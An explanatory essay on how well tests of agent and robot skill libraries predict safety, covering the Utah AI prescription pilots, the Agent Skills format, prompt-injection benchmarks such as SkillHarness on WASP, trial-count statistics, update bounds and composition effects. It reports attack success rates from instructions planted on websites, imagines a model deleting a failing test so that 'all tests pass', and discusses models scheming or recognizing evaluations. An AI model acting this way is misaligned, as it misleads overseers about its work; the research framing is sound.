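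A patient verifies their identity, gives consent, answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The app rates the severity of the acne and, within 10 to 15 minutes, produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Physicians check fewer of these prescriptions as the pilot goes on. The company's plan, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), has three stages:

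| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company must show 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

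The state's contract with the company also makes the service difficult to expand. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot runs for 12 months and the company may offer only what its proposal specifies. The company and two state bodies must sign any amendment, and this requirement would serve as an admission gate for any treatment the company wanted to add.

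Doctors already know what the treatments do, so the pilot mainly tests the selector. A cream that is safe for most people can still be wrong for a particular patient, for instance because the rash isn't acne. The 95% target measures such errors more directly than each cream's safety record does. It would also allow five disagreements in the first 100 prescriptions, and how much those matter depends on what they are about.

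An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, led to an argument about how much protection a formulary, or list of permitted drugs, gives. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the renewals as routine and based on guidelines. The Utah Medical Board (2026) disagreed in a letter, writing that every refill calls for clinical judgment about doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that without it patients could stay on outdated treatments for months or years. A month later, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether the AI should need access to a patient's existing health record, and listed the formulary's design among four mitigating considerations. A careful formulary limits how much harm a wrong renewal can do, but it can't prevent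 renewals of permitted drugs that no longer suit the patient, which were the board's concern.

### Skills as folders of instructions

Agent skills, which many general-purpose agents use, are a much looser arrangement. Anthropic introduced the format in 2025 and published it as an open standard that December, and other companies have since adopted it. A skill is a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the file starts with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow, in any format. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

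The agent loads a skill in three stages. At startup, it reads only the name and description of every skill, about 100 tokens each. If a description matches the task, the agent reads the full instructions, which should be under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only if it needs them. An agent with 50 skills therefore starts with about 5,000 tokens of names and descriptions instead of up to 250,000 tokens of instructions.

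Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF files. When a user wants to fill out a form, Claude selects the skill based on its description and opens SKILL.md, then reads a second file about forms that SKILL.md refers to. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts every field from a form. Claude can run such code "at its discretion", so it could also write its own script or try to read the form without one.

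The description sets the condition for starting the skill, but no software checks whether that condition holds. SayCan estimated from the robot's current situation whether a skill would work, whereas the language model has to judge from a short text by the skill's author. That text may be as vague as "Helps with PDFs", the specification's example of a poor description.

Users can also choose skills themselves. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typing a skill's name runs it, and a setting can prevent the model from starting that skill on its own. The same name can refer to different instructions on different computers. If a project and a developer's personal folder both contain a skill called "deploy", the personal one runs, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. So even if a team has reviewed its deployment skill, a colleague's agent could follow an older, unreviewed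 version from the colleague's personal folder.

Agent skills are an advisory library, because opening one doesn't take away the model's other abilities. After reading the PDF skill, Claude still has the command line and all its other tools. According to Anthropic, the skills that come with Claude Code give the model detailed instructions and let it organize the work, while most of the program's built-in commands execute fixed logic.

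A skill can list "allowed tools", such as reading files and running certain commands, in an optional field. Listing a tool only approves it in advance, and nothing in the specification blocks unlisted tools. The field is experimental, and Anthropic notes that it has no effect when developers run skills through its software development kit. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the specification "heavily under-specified" and gave this field as an example. Developers who want a firm limit have to build it into the software around the model, for example with a permission system.

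### Why reviewing the text does not fix the behavior

Anthropic advises users to audit skills from less trusted sources before installing them, by reading all the files and looking for suspicious code or connections to outside websites. An audit can catch a malicious script, but it reveals much less about what the agent will do, because a general model has to interpret the skill's instructions.

Anthropic's documentation includes a short skill that summarizes recent changes to a program and then tells the agent to "list any risks you notice". A reviewer can approve this sentence in seconds, but what the agent notices depends on the model. The reviewer also can't see everything the model will read, because the software runs a command and inserts the program's latest changes into the text before the model receives it. If one of these changes contained planted instructions, the model would receive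 them inside an approved skill.

The same sentence can also lead to different behavior after the developer replaces the model. Suppose a skill contains the instruction "make sure all tests pass before you finish". One model fixes the program, while its successor might take the instruction more literally and delete the failing test. The results of testing the skill with the first model would then no longer describe the agent's behavior, even though no one has edited the skill. Claude Code has a command that searches prompts and skills for instructions written for older models and suggests changes.

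In *SkillHarness*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave learned skills to several models and tested them on websites where an attacker had planted instructions. Results varied widely by model. With Qwen3.6-plus, the agent completed 88.1% of tasks and none of the attacks succeeded. With the smaller MAI-UI-8B, it completed 41.6% of tasks and 31.8% of the attacks succeeded. Weaker models weren't always easier to attack. OpenCUA-7B completed only 21.4% of tasks, but just 1.2% of attacks on it succeeded. Some of these differences would probably exist without the skills, but Chen and colleagues did not report how each model performs without them.

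They also noticed that skills written by a strong model can leave out details that the strong model fills in for itself, so a weaker model performs them less reliably. A company that tests its skills with an expensive model and then switches to a cheaper one could have this problem even if the skill files stay the same.

### Finding the right skill among 34,000

A skill can help only if the agent opens it. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents fail to open skills and how this affects their performance. They used 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark with human-written skills for each task. One task is to find the days on which certain US measuring stations recorded flooding. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds, and how to count the days.

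The researchers made the choice harder step by step, and ran every task three times in each condition:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6, tasks passed | Qwen3.5, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must load all the skills written for the task | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| The agent has these skills and decides which to load | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Other skills are mixed in, for a total of five | 43.5% | 33.7% |
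| The agent searches about 34,000 skills, including the right ones | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| The agent searches the same collection without the right ones | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude's pass rate fell by 17 points between the first condition and the hardest search. It lost about 12 of these points before it had to search, when the right skills were already available and it only needed to open them. Claude loaded all of them in 49% of runs without distractors and 31% of runs with distractors. It was choosing among just five skills at that stage, so the size of the collection can't explain this part of the loss. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to recognize useful skills from names and descriptions alone.

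A third model, Kimi K2.5, lost performance at a different point. Its pass rate was about the same whether it had to load the skills (38.5%) or could choose (38.9%), but fell to 33.5% when it had to search and to 19.8% when the right skills weren't in the collection. Kimi opened at least one skill in 86% of free-choice runs, compared with 62% for Claude, but passed fewer tasks, so opening more skills evidently isn't enough if the model can't use them well. Each model ran in its own agent software, which affects how readily it opens skills.

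In the hardest condition, Claude scored three points higher than with no skills, while Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models are misled into following unhelpful instructions in irrelevant skills. That is plausible, but three points is only about eight of the 252 runs in each condition, so these differences could be due to chance. The overall decline is much larger. The models date from around the beginning of 2026, and newer ones may choose better.

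An agent can't read the descriptions of all 34,198 skills, which at 100 tokens each would fill about 3.4 million tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore compared several ways of searching, and measured what share of the right skills appeared in the top five results. A single search for skills similar in meaning to the task found 47.0%. An agent that could try several queries, but only by keyword, found 26.6%. The best method let the agent search repeatedly by keyword and by meaning, including in the full text of the skills, and found 65.5%. Even among the top ten results, this method found only 68.3%, so it missed nearly a third of the right skills.

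The researchers then let the agent revise the skills it had found. It attempted the task, assessed which skills had helped, and wrote a new set that combined the useful parts. When the right skills were in the collection, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. Kimi's fell from 33.5% to 26.7%, perhaps because it misidentified the useful skills. When the right skills were missing, Claude's pass rate did not improve.

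This improvement has a drawback for a library of vetted skills, because the agent follows instructions that it wrote a few minutes ago and that nobody has reviewed. Liu and colleagues also tried improving each skill without reference to the task. A developer could do this in advance and review the results before release, but it raised Claude's pass rate by only 1.9 points, compared with 8.1 for task-specific improvement.

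### Checking whether a skill applies

Liu's agents had to judge whether a skill was relevant, but they had no separate way to check whether it was safe to use at that moment. Chen and colleagues' SkillHarness adds such a check for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

The library has two levels. A macro skill describes a strategy for a type of task, such as editing a record. It includes sequences of actions that have worked, the signs that each is complete, lessons from failures, and risk guards, which are conditions that must hold before the agent uses the skill. For example, the user must have consented before the agent submits their data. A micro skill is a short piece of code for an operation like clicking "submit", with blanks that the software fills in from the current screen.

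The agent chooses and checks skills in a loop:

1. A language model finds up to three macro skills that match the task and the current screen.
2. A planner, which is also a language model, compares their risk guards with the situation. If the situation doesn't fit, the planner blocks the micro skills linked to that strategy.
3. The planner sets the next small step and predicts what should change on the screen.
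4. If the planner has selected a micro skill, the agent runs it. Otherwise, a language model works out the action itself.
5. The planner compares the new screen with its prediction before it continues.

The fourth step can be written as

action = EXEC(*m*, *u*, *s*) if the planner has selected a micro skill *m*, and LLM(*u*, *s*, *M*) otherwise

where *u* is the next small step, *s* is the current state of the screen and *M* is the set of macro skills found for the task. The second case makes this an advisory library. The hospital robot stops when no skill fits, but this agent improvises. Chen and colleagues argue that improvising is the safer option on a changing website, because stored code would run straight through an unexpected warning that a language model could read. It also means that the agent relies on untested behavior in precisely the situations that its skills don't cover.

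Chen and colleagues tested the system on WASP, a benchmark with planted instructions on a code-hosting site and a discussion forum. They compared it with ASI, which learns skills from successful attempts at training tasks, and SkillWeaver, which learns from tasks that the agent sets itself.

| How the agent learned | Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | No skills | 56.4% | 20.0% |
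| Training tasks | ASI | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Training tasks | SkillHarness | 85.0% | 2.5% |
| Its own tasks | No skills | 57.1% | 16.7% |
| Its own tasks | SkillWeaver | 77.4% | 9.5% |
| Its own tasks | SkillHarness | 79.8% | 1.2% |

Attacks were more than three times as likely to succeed against an agent using ASI's skills as against one with no skills. A skill that worked during training can evidently be dangerous on a page that an attacker has changed. SkillHarness greatly reduced the number of successful attacks and completed the most tasks, so the checks didn't make the agent too cautious to be useful.

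On ST-WebAgentBench, which tests whether agents follow a website's policies, SkillHarness raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 14.2% to 31.3% after learning skills from training tasks. Only one of its 46 learned skills violated the policies, compared with 12 of 16 for ASI and 17 of 39 for SkillWeaver. All three methods had access to the policies while learning, so the result doesn't show how safe the skills would be under policies that were unavailable during learning.

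Chen and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the information about when each skill applies, the rate of successful attacks on WASP rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, and the task completion rate fell from 79.8% to 76.2%. Removing the micro skills, which are stored code, changed neither rate. Stored code is the part of the library that engineers could test most easily, but on this benchmark the measurable benefit came from the written strategies and the conditions for using them.

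Those conditions are also text that the planner has to interpret correctly, which may partly explain why so many attacks on MAI-UI-8B succeeded. The conditions cover only the kinds of risk that came up while the agent was learning, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar attack can still get past them.

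## What tests of a fixed library prove, and what survives an update

A hospital needs to know how often the whole delivery robot will fail, and success rates for single skills aren't enough to establish that. The safety case for a closed library therefore relies on four further premises. If all four hold, each skill should fail about as rarely in the hospital as it did in the tests. Failures that arise only when one skill follows another need separate evidence.

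| Premise | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each skill fails rarely | Repeated trials, or a mathematical proof | Too few trials, or trials that are too alike |
| Only these skills can run | A review of the code between the selector and the motors | A maintenance mode or an unchecked setting lets other behavior through |
| The selector uses each skill in tested conditions | Records of how common each condition is in tests and in use | A new building, a new selector, or planted instructions |
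| The deployed robot is the tested robot | Version records for weights, code, settings and sensors | An update, a different camera, or memory that builds up in use |

Ordinary code can restrict the selector to listed skills, as it did in the disassembly robot, so a reviewer may need to inspect only a short program. That program should also limit settings, such as speed, that the selector passes along.

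Developers need careful records to show that the deployed system is the one that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as evidence of reliability only if they ran on the deployed version of the software. Carmakers already work under such rules. Their safety standard, ISO 26262, requires evidence for individual software components and formal control of every change to them, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

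AI developers can be less precise about what they tested. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its models could not cause severe harm within the company by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found it unclear what the tested system included, because a deployed version might have extra tools or context from earlier work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that developers tie their evaluation results to an identified configuration. A company that builds a product on the model could then tell when a change has made the results out of date.

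Some safety engineers object to relying so heavily on tests. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize safety cases based on the developer having looked for problems before release and found none. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. For the hospital robot, such a decision might be to fit motors too weak to injure anyone, which would protect people whichever skill was running, even after a change of weights.

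### How many clean trials it takes

If a skill fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the manufacturer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a skill fails less than once in 1,000 uses. It needs enough trials that a skill with a failure rate of 0.001 would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) = 2,994.2

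So it takes 2,995 trials without a single failure. If the manufacturer decides in advance to tolerate one failure, it takes about 4,740.

Less demanding claims require far fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning and finds that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts. AdvBench, a commonly used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59% chance of giving none across all 520.

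With 50 skills, it is more likely that at least one bad skill will pass by luck. If every skill were exactly at the limit and had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 92%. To keep the overall risk of admitting a bad skill at 5%, the manufacturer can reduce each skill's chance of passing at the limit to 0.1%. This raises the requirement to 6,905 clean trials per skill, or 345,250 for the library.

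There is a cheaper rule, which is to release the library only if none of the 50 skills fails even once. A library with a bad skill can then get through only if that skill passes, so 2,995 trials of each skill are enough, or 149,750 in total. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, give a general formula for systems whose parts have all passed their tests. With confidence 1 − α, the system's failure rate *q* satisfies

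*q* ≤ ln(1/α) / *N*

where *N* is the smallest number of tests that any group of parts has received, counting only groups whose joint failure would make the system fail. If the robot fails whenever any one skill fails, *N* is the number of trials of the least-tested skill. If it fails only when both a skill and its backup fail, the trials of the two add up. For a robot, though, this assumes that the backup starts from a situation like those in its tests, and a failed first attempt may have changed the situation.

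The rule that requires fewer trials is hard to satisfy. Suppose that each skill fails once in 10,000 uses, ten times better than the manufacturer needs to show. The chance of completing all 149,750 trials without a failure is then about three in ten million. Under the rule that judges each skill separately, a skill this good has an even chance of passing its 6,905 trials. The manufacturer would reject about half of an adequate library or have to plan for larger tests that tolerate a few failures.

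All of these numbers assume independent trials. Three thousand attempts on the same laboratory door are much less informative than the same number on many different doors. Salako and Muhammad point out that a vehicle's successive decisions may be linked, so independence is at best an approximation. They also want test records to state how the system failed. In their example, software that decides whether a car should brake makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that lists only "four failures" would be the same if all four were missed dangers. They find that assessors working from such incomplete data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

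Better-chosen tests can provide more evidence per trial. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failure of that attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. The numbers are illustrative, but the principle applies to robots too. A manufacturer could learn more about its door skill's weaknesses by testing it on the doors most likely to make it fail, though it still would not know how often the skill fails on ordinary rounds.

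### How the selector can undo the result

A skill's failure rate depends on the conditions in which it is used. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) therefore requires tests to match the "operational profile", so that each kind of case makes up the same share of the tests as of real use. In a skill library, the selector largely determines how often each skill faces each kind of case.

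Suppose the push-bar skill passes all 6,905 of the manufacturer's tests, 69 of which (1%) use heavy fire doors. The skill never fails on ordinary doors but fails 2% of the time on heavy ones, so it had about a one-in-four chance of passing every test. The manufacturer's claim is still correct, because the failure rate for this mix of doors is only 0.02%. Then the hospital opens a wing where half the doors are heavy. The failure rate there is 1%, which is 50 times higher than in the tests and ten times the claimed limit of 0.1%, even though the weights haven't changed and the robot has run only approved skills.

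In general, if no situation is more than *w* times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *w* times the rate in the tests. In the hospital example, *w* is 50. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) applies this rule to changes in the requests that a language model receives. If the tests left out a situation that occurs in use, there is no finite *w*, and the tests provide no limit on the failure rate.

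A selector can cause such a shift even if the building doesn't change. If it tries one candidate after another, as the hospital robot did with the C-shaped bar, it will regularly use skills on cases where nobody has tested them. Replacing the selector with a more capable language model may again change which cases each skill is used on, even if nobody edits the skills.

One remedy is to block a skill outside its tested conditions, though this means more calls to the porter. Another is to test each important condition separately. The manufacturer already has 69 clean trials on heavy doors, so it needs another 2,926 clean trials to make the 1-in-1,000 claim for those doors alone.

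### What a small change in behavior guarantees

When the weights change, the old test results describe a different system. They could still be useful if the developer knew how far the new behavior differs from the old. The natural measure is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems give to the same event. Since a failure is an event,

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + TV(old, new)

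Total variation is hard to measure directly, so developers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two systems *P* and *Q*,

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) · ln( *P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *y*. This is the average, over the outputs of *P*, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output is under *P* than under *Q*. Pinsker's inequality, which *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) proves for any event, connects the two measures: TV ≤ √(KL/2).

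Suppose the old failure rate is 0.001 and the update has a KL divergence of 0.02, so the outputs hardly differ on average. Adding the square root of 0.02/2, which is 0.1, to the old rate gives an upper limit of 0.101 on the new failure rate. The developer could promise at most one failure in 1,000 uses before the update, but this calculation guarantees only a limit of about one in ten afterwards.

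Pinsker's inequality overstates how much the failure rate could rise when failures are rare. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined version that is much tighter when the failure rate is small. A still more exact method uses a step in the proof from *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, which shows that sorting all outputs into just "failure" and "no failure" can't increase the divergence between the two systems. For the same numbers, this method limits the new failure rate to about 0.012 if the average in the KL formula is over the new system's outputs, and to 0.024 if it is over the old system's.

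Failures could still become 12 to 24 times as common. An update that moved probability only into failures would reach these limits, so a developer who knows only the KL divergence can't guarantee a smaller increase. Guaranteeing that the failure rate at most doubles would require a divergence more than 50 times smaller, below about 0.0004.

A small average change in behavior can still be dangerous. If a robot behaves exactly as before in 999 situations and very differently in one, its average change is small, but that one situation may involve a patient in the doorway. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) discusses a stricter measure that limits the change for every output. If no output becomes more than twice as probable, the failure rate can't more than double. But establishing such a limit for everything a system might do is much harder than estimating an average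 from a sample.

*MMLA* (2026) adds that a KL limit measured on the cases used for an update does not automatically cover new situations or the effects of using tools. It also proves that the total variation distance from the original system after several updates is at most the sum of √(KL/2) over those updates. If each update has a KL divergence of 0.02, this bound reaches 1 after ten updates and no longer guarantees anything, because total variation can never exceed 1.

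### What updates change in practice

Real updates usually do better than the worst case. Usama and Qadir trained 256 updated versions of six language models and counted how often each changed its answers to multiple-choice questions outside the area the update was meant to affect. Updates with an average KL divergence between 0.01 and 0.03 changed 1.4% to 5.2% of these answers. Across all 256 versions, updates with a larger divergence almost always changed more answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) found a similar relationship between a model's divergence from its original version and how much it forgot during fine-tuning. KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign, although a low value is only weak evidence against rare failures.

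Overall scores can hide how much an update changes a model's answers, though some of those changes may be improvements. When Usama and Qadir trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, its accuracy on non-medical questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, but it gave a different answer to 9.9% of those questions, and 7.7% switched from right to wrong or the reverse. A hospital that had checked the model's answers before the training would have to check them again afterward.

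Even a frozen model doesn't always give the same answers. When Usama and Qadir ran one on the same questions in different batches, tiny numerical differences changed 0.7% to 0.95% of the answers. Nearly all of these were close calls between two options. Their method can't certify a rate of change below this level, so it can't show that an update altered fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) try to avoid retesting by limiting how the weights can change. They calculate a region around the current weights and prove that every set of weights inside it meets a chosen requirement. If an update lands outside the region, the software moves it back in, so the proof holds whatever data produced the update. In their experiments, however, the requirement is average accuracy on an earlier task, such as recognizing handwritten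 digits or hate speech. That average can stay the same while one rare failure becomes much more common.

### The cost of testing every version

Without a usable guarantee, a cautious developer would treat each set of weights as a new system. A developer that updated its model every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, would then have to test 1,752 versions a year.

| Claim, each for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | Clean trials per version | Trials per year |
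|---|---|---|
| One kind of failure, 95% confidence for each version | 2,995 | 5.2 million |
| One kind of failure, 95% confidence for all the year's versions together | about 10,460 | 18.3 million |
| 50 separate skills, 95% confidence for each version | 345,250 | 605 million |

The middle row is higher because each of the 1,752 versions a developer tests could pass by luck. Stopping early also makes a lucky pass more likely. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary confidence bound after every five samples and stopped as soon as the result looked good enough. This approved 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%. Statistical tests designed for continuous checking avoid this but need somewhat more samples. To show a rate below 2%, one such test needed 172 clean samples, compared with 149 for a test of fixed size.

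Whether this much testing is practical depends on the system. If a robot needs a minute to try a door, ten robots working nonstop could finish 2,995 trials before the next update. Testing 50 skills in that time would take more than 1,150 robots. Software is easier to test, since 100 copies of a coding agent could complete 2,995 ten-minute tasks in five hours. The developer would still need a reliable automatic way to recognize failures, and would learn about only one kind of failure.

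Old test results can keep some of their value after an update. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a way to combine them with new tests if there are good reasons to think the new version is no worse. A general record of improvement isn't a good enough reason. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that reliability can fall from one version to the next even when the overall trend is upward, and concludes that every software version of a self-driving car needs some road testing of its own.

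### Evaluations that expire

Testing every version assumes that there are separate versions to test. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that has no separate versions because it learns whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. An evaluator tests model M and writes a report. Users also get M if the weights are frozen, but if CodeBot keeps learning, they get M′, then M″, and after enough learning the report no longer describes the system they are using.

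This can happen without an attacker. Some users object when CodeBot refuses to help with hacking techniques, and many of them are security professionals with legitimate reasons. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies its users, it may start to refuse less often, including when users have bad reasons for asking. The same weights hold its safety training and its coding skills, so learning about one can overwrite the other. CodeBot might also get better at exploiting software flaws by talking to researchers who study them, and the original test would then underestimate its capabilities.

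Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current evaluations are too expensive to repeat continually. A model might also adapt to the evaluations, especially if it learns from them. Developers can reduce this risk by testing a copy with learning switched off. But if they keep only the updates that pass a particular set of tests, the system may still get better at those tests without becoming much safer.

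An article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may drift before someone has to evaluate it again. This is a sensible way to flag large changes, but if the limit restricts only the average change, it has the same weakness as the KL calculation. The article also proposes keeping the parts responsible for safe behavior separate from the parts that learn, and checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. Such checks could reveal damage before it affects behavior, but according to the article, the tools do not exist yet.

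### Trajectories instead of snapshots

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how a system could change as it learns, as well as its starting state. They describe a system at any moment by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests). The way this profile changes as the system learns is its trajectory, and two copies with different users have different trajectories.

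Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long series of simulated sessions. Some copies would meet ordinary users, some would meet attackers, and others could choose their own next tasks. The evaluators would pause learning at regular intervals to measure each copy's profile. They could then estimate how often normal use leads to bad behavior and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it. They would also use the recorded trajectories to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy is about to change.

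The sample-size formula applies here too, except that each trial is now a simulated trajectory covering a copy's whole deployment. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 copies go wrong takes 299 independent trajectories without a bad one. If the true rate were 1 in 100 and a hospital group had 30 robots that each learned alone, there would be a 26% chance that at least one went wrong. Checking whether a copy's failure rate is still below 1 in 1,000 at the end of its trajectory takes another 2,995 trials of that copy.

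Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two possible obstacles from the theory of dynamical systems. Learning may be chaotic, with tiny differences in early experience growing until long-range forecasts are useless, as in weather forecasting. A system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behavior that it settles into and rarely leaves. Even if every simulated copy settles into a harmless pattern, there may be a harmful one that only an unusual series of inputs would reach, so simulations can reveal the problem but cannot rule it out, however many are run.

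Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that only experiments can settle whether any general-purpose learning system can avoid these obstacles, and they recommend starting with the memory features of current chatbots. They also argue that filtering a system's output is not enough, because the system may learn to do something the filter's designers did not anticipate. Trajectory evaluation is still a research proposal. The forecasting study they cite predicts how a language model changes as evidence accumulates in its context window, which is much easier than predicting how it changes over months of weight updates.

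### Frozen systems in a changing world

Defenders of adaptation can reply that frozen systems also end up outside the conditions they were tested in, because the world changes around them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence survives in a fairly mild case. The self-driving car and the city stay the same, but winter turns to summer, and the share of difficult driving situations falls from 14% to 9%. The assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter for the car. But under the paper's cautious assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 failure-free summer ones.

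This is a serious objection to treating a safety case as permanent, but a change in the world affects test results differently from a change in the weights. A frozen robot's results for heavy doors still describe how it handles them. If heavy doors become more common, the manufacturer can recalculate the overall failure rate and run extra tests only where it has too few results. Updating the weights puts the results for every kind of door in doubt. An adapting robot must also handle the new building, although it may learn to handle the doors better. Freezing therefore makes old evidence easier to reuse, provided that someone tracks what the robot encounters and the tests included something similar.

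A frozen system can also have failures that appear only at scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a model may behave safely in a small trial but give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean nearly a million failures in a billion requests. Instead of only counting failures, they estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behavior. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

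A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that systems that learn in use might come to recognize evaluators by their formal wording and systematic questions. A frozen model could have learned to do the same in training. More trials don't solve this problem because, as Kaur explains, if a model adopts one strategy whenever it suspects a test, all its answers depend on that strategy and the trials are no longer independent. Even after 2,995 clean results, the evaluator may know only how the model behaves when it believes it is being tested. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case concluded that behavioral tests alone can't justify a high-stakes deployment if nobody can inspect how the model works inside.

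For a skill library, this concern applies mainly to the selector. A fixed routine for pushing a door cannot recognize a test, but a language model that chooses among such routines might. The manufacturer can rely on trials to assess the routine, but to assess the selector it also needs records of the choices the selector makes in ordinary use.

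## How separately tested behaviors combine into untested ones

A manufacturer can test the hospital robot's 50 skills one at a time, but the robot runs them in sequence. Fifty skills give 2,450 ordered pairs (50 × 49) and 117,600 ordered triples (50 × 49 × 48), even if no skill repeats within a sequence. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each sequence takes 2,995 trials without a failure, so testing all the pairs would take 7.3 million trials and testing all the triples would take 352 million. At one minute per trial, one robot would take about 14 years to test the pairs and 670 years to test the triples.

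Long sequences also fail more often than their parts. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Raising that to 95% would require each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Real failures are often linked. If bad lighting causes all of them, the steps fail in the same runs, and the sequence could succeed as often as 95% of the time. If no two steps fail in the same run, the sequence succeeds only 50% of the time.

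Even the 50% figure assumes that a step works as well after other steps as it did in its own tests. The exact formula is

P(all succeed) = P(step 1) · P(step 2 | step 1 succeeded) · P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2 succeeded) · …

A test of one skill measures how often it succeeds from a starting position the tester chose. In use, the previous skill determines the starting position. Suppose a robot puts a cup down correctly in 95% of tests, but only 60% of the time when it is holding the cup by the rim. The grasping skill passes its own tests whenever the cup ends up in the gripper, so nobody notices the problem until the robot runs both skills. This is a composition effect, a behavior that appears in a combination but did not appear when each item was tested alone.

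### What one skill leaves for the next

In software, one skill can leave behind data or a permission that another skill can use. Suppose an assistant has one skill that reads a folder of expense receipts and another that posts messages to a website. Neither skill could publish the receipts alone, because the first can't send anything and the second can't open files. But the assistant can use both to publish them, because the text of the receipts stays in its context window.

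Trust can carry over from one skill to another in the same way. Suppose one skill scans software packages for viruses and another installs packages. If the scan finds no viruses, the agent may treat the report as permission to install and skip the questions it would otherwise ask. Even if the report is correct, a package without a virus can still be the wrong one to install.

A skill can also change an agent's behavior just by being available. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) compares coding agents that have one skill for a job with agents that have two similar ones. Agents with one skill left it unused in 30.3% of runs. When the researchers added a similar skill, agents left the original unused in about half of runs, using only the added skill in 12.1% and neither skill in 38.0%. They completed about as many tasks as before, so a tester who recorded only completion would have missed the change.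 If the original skill tells the agent to make a backup before deploying a program, an agent that doesn't use the skill may deploy the program successfully without making the backup.

*One Skill Takes Over* (2026) examines which requirements agents drop when two skill files have equal priority. Most of the dropped requirements did not conflict with the other file, so checking the files for contradictions would miss them. Merging the two files can help, especially if the merged file includes a correct example that follows both. But the merged file is a new skill that the tests of the originals don't cover.

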